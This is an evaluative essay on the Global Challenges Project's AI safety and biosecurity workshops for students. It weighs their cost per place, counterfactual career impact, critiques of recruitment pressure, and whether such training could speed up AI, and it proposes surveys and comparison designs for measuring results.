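Topaz's loose comparison of GCP with SPAR is little help to a funder choosing between them. If the costs are similar and the effects are within a factor of ten of each other, a dollar spent on GCP could do between a tenth and ten times as much good as a dollar spent on SPAR.

Topaz gave no cost for either programme. The comparison may also be out of date, because Kairos now plans to hire research managers for SPAR and worry less about limiting costs such as computing. SPAR's rapid growth, however, lowers its cost per person by spreading fixed costs over more people.

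Kairos also gave no figures for its later claim that short workshops are the best way it knows to move people who already know about AI safety into full-time work. Even if the claim is true, it gives little support for using workshops to introduce people to the subject for the first time.

Bergal agrees with Kairos, lists GCP's workshops among the events that tend to work, and writes of "massive amounts of evidence" for workshops for young people. The evidence in the post is the 2023 survey and the nine accounts, although Coefficient Giving also holds written survey answers that Bergal couldn't share. Coefficient Giving funds the workshops, so its agreement isn't independent confirmation.

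The organiser Trevor Levin guessed in *University Groups Should Do More Retreats* (2022) that 5 to 10% of people at student retreats, which are similar to GCP's workshops, make a major change in their priorities. Levin had little confidence in the number, and was answering a reader who had made many contacts at such events without becoming much more motivated. At a GCP workshop of 30 people, that rate would mean two or three such changes, some of which would never lead to a job.

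### What a place costs

Open Philanthropy's *Global Challenges Project General Support November 2024* (2024) doesn't give how many workshops the $496,000 paid for. The Global Challenges Project planned six for 2025, and each workshop usually has 20 to 35 people. If the money covered all six and nothing else, it paid for 120 to 210 places. If only four took place, as seems likely, it paid for 80 to 140.

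| Workshops paid for | Cost per place with 20 people at each | Cost per place with 35 people at each |
|---|---|---|
| Six | $4,130 | $2,360 |
| Four | $6,200 | $3,540 |

The true cost could lie outside this range. The $441,000 in Open Philanthropy's *Global Challenges Project General Support 2024* (2024) may have covered some of the same workshops, which would raise the cost per place. If GCP had unspent money when it moved to Kairos, the cost per place was lower. The estimate also leaves out the $35 fee, the fares students paid themselves and the time of any unpaid guest speakers.

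Even $6,200 is only about one month's stipend at the Generator Residency. A workshop can therefore change far fewer careers per participant than a residency and still be worth funding.

The most important figure for a funder is the cost per career change that the workshop caused. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people attend at a cost of $4,000 each, and ten of them later take jobs in AI safety or biosecurity. The total of $400,000 works out to $40,000 per career change. But if five of the ten would have taken such jobs anyway, the workshop caused only five changes, at $80,000 each. If eight would have, it caused two, at $200,000 each.

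This problem is probably large for GCP, because it admits students who have already shown an interest in the two fields. Some of them would enter those fields without a workshop, only later. Catherine Brewer, one of the nine people in Bergal's post, thought her friends at Oxford had led her to take AI safety seriously perhaps six months sooner. Counting that as a whole new career would exaggerate her friends' effect, but six months could matter a lot to someone who expects the critical years for AI to come soon.

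### Pressure and poor reasoning

The published objections are mostly about student recruitment or training programmes in general, but one critic names GCP. In *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, Dave, a former president of Columbia University's EA group, describes asking five students at the end of an introductory course what the world's most pressing problem was. Two chose AI safety, though neither had any background in AI. Dave pushed those two to apply to conferences and GCP workshops, and didn't follow up with the three who had chosen climate change or global health. He later came to think that something had probably gone wrong in the two students' reasoning.

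Dave was criticising his own recruiting, not describing a GCP workshop. But his story matters for interpreting GCP's results, because if group leaders mostly send students who already favour AI safety, more of those students would have entered the field anyway.

Another retreat he describes is closer to what happens at GCP. He was among confident people discussing ideas that were new to him, and he had no time to look up counterarguments. Nearly everyone told him that AI safety came first, and he went home agreeing. It took him months to conclude that he had been "duped". Dave also objects to urging newcomers to take ideas seriously before they can tell good arguments from bad ones, which is how a GCP workshop begins, according to Kairos's outline.

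*Bad Omens in Current Community Building* reports a related complaint from a student in an introductory EA course. In the first session, the organisers asked for criticism and thanked him for his. He said they gave him no satisfying answers and then built on the claims he had questioned.

Levin defends such events in his post. He writes that many people he met had long accepted the arguments but kept doing other things, and that a retreat gave them time to decide whether to act. He had also seen retreats correct misunderstandings that had survived a whole introductory course. One commenter on Dave's post had worked with CFAR, an organisation that teaches reasoning skills, and said its workshops deliberately used an intense atmosphere to make people receptive to new ways of thinking. The commenter considered this risky, but admired the staff for teaching only how to think and never promoting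 a cause. GCP can't fully use that defence, because it also introduces students to two particular fields and to jobs in them.

Dave suspected that he was overestimating teachers' influence, because the students who become deeply involved tend to have already held similar views. If he is right, workshops pressure people less than he feared, but they also change fewer careers than Kairos hopes.

Another objection concerns people who already do useful work elsewhere. A commenter on Bergal's post had met dozens of people who seemed to feel pressure to work on AI regardless of their skills or interests. Someone replied that AI safety needs many kinds of people, and that Kairos has tried to word its decision emails to encourage people better suited to other work to consider it.

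### Are retreats worth the money?

*How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (Anchorage Daily News, 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars on a talent pipeline to combat rogue AI. It also described a fellowship that could pay student leaders as much as $80,000 a year. These figures concern the whole effort, of which GCP was a tiny part.

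Levin's change of mind is more relevant to a workshop. In a 2022 post, he said retreats might be the most important thing a university group could do and linked to GCP's guide to running them. By August 2023 he no longer endorsed the post. He had found retreats more costly than he realised, partly agreed with Dave about their role in EA groups' problems, and thought each event needed a clear purpose and a specific audience. GCP's workshops have a clear subject, but their audience ranges from the undecided to the fully committed.

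Student groups can also run retreats cheaply. Levin estimated that a Harvard retreat for about 32 people took roughly 10 to 12 hours to organise. It brought in no outside professionals, though, and meeting them is much of what GCP's extra money buys. GCP would therefore have to show that these professionals make enough difference to justify the cost.

Spending can also persuade people by itself. Aric Floyd, another of Bergal's nine, recalled that the "kind of absurd" resources spent on each place at a 2022 workshop on AI risk felt like a signal that he in particular should think about the problem. Organisers who want students to judge the arguments on their merits have a reason to keep the venue modest.

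### Could the training speed up AI?

The commenter who feared that Kairos's training could speed up AI companies was writing about all its programmes, not GCP in particular. The commenter imagined that AI progress needs nine people making systems more capable for every one working on safety, and that plenty of people want the well-paid capability jobs. A programme that trained equal numbers of both might then speed up AI by supplying the safety researchers that companies were short of.

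In the comments on Bergal's post, a defender of MATS used invented numbers to argue the opposite. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS adds 500 to each group, the ratio falls from 10 to 1 to 7 to 1. Safety's share of researchers grows even though half the trainees went into capabilities. A commenter from MATS added that alumni working in safety actually outnumber those in capabilities by 8 to 1.

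These arguments depend on different views of what safety research does. The defender assumes that the world gets safer as the share of researchers working on safety grows. Kairos's critic thinks companies may need safety work to go faster, in which case even an 8 to 1 record could be bad. Another commenter on Bergal's post suggested asking whether a programme mostly sends people to places that reward building more powerful AI or to places that reward helping others understand the situation.

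Bergal replied that so much money and talent now enters AI for other reasons that these programmes can do little to speed it up. That seems right for a few hundred students a year, most of them years away from a senior research job. The objection about speeding up AI also doesn't apply to participants who go into biosecurity. But GCP hasn't published where its participants work, so outsiders can't check how many joined AI companies or what they do there.

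### Checks that Kairos or a funder could run

A survey at the end of a workshop is easy to misread. Brown University Pandemic Center's *Biosecurity policy inspires next generation experts* (2024) reported that 76% of participants in a Washington workshop were more likely to pursue a career in biosecurity policy afterwards. The participants were already considering such careers, and "more likely" could describe a tiny change.

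A better survey would ask every applicant the same questions before the selectors decide and again after the workshop. It could ask what they expect to be doing in a year, how likely they are to work in either field, and what they think is the best argument against doing so. The last question would help test the objection about pressure, because students who had thought for themselves should get better at stating the opposing case, whatever they conclude. The selectors shouldn't see the first set of answers, or applicants will exaggerate their enthusiasm.

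Organisers also need to choose their goals carefully. *Midwest EA's Next Steps Retreat Post-Mortem* is unusually open and lists a student retreat's goals in order of priority, with ways to measure them. But the first goal was to increase the number of highly engaged EAs, which rewards organisers for winning people over. GCP could instead count participants who made a well-informed decision, including those who decided to work on something else.

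A follow-up after a year would show which intentions lasted. Staff should ask about jobs, courses, fellowships and projects, and report how many people didn't reply. For those people, Kairos could repeat the method it used to find the 80, in which an agent searched and staff checked the results. Kairos is also piloting Talent Commons, a database of programme participants and job applicants who agree to be included, and hopes it will eventually help track what programmes achieve.

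To estimate how many career changes would have happened anyway, Kairos could compare applicants it narrowly admitted with those it narrowly rejected. If each of six workshops a year supplied ten people to each group, there would be only 60 per group. If 10% of those admitted and 5% of those rejected worked in the field a year later, that would be six people against three, which could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a difference at the usual level of statistical significance, Kairos would need about 430 people in each group, or seven years of workshops.

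Kairos could get an answer sooner by measuring more common outcomes. If half of those admitted had started a relevant project or joined another programme, compared with 30% of those rejected, about 90 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference. Kairos could reach that number in a year and a half.

GCP's selection process complicates the comparison between attendees and rejected applicants. It looks for people who would benefit most at their present stage, so it may reject some applicants because they are already well advanced. Those applicants would probably do well without a workshop, which would make the workshops look less useful than they are. Kairos could avoid this by filling the last few places at each workshop by lottery among applicants it considers equally suitable.
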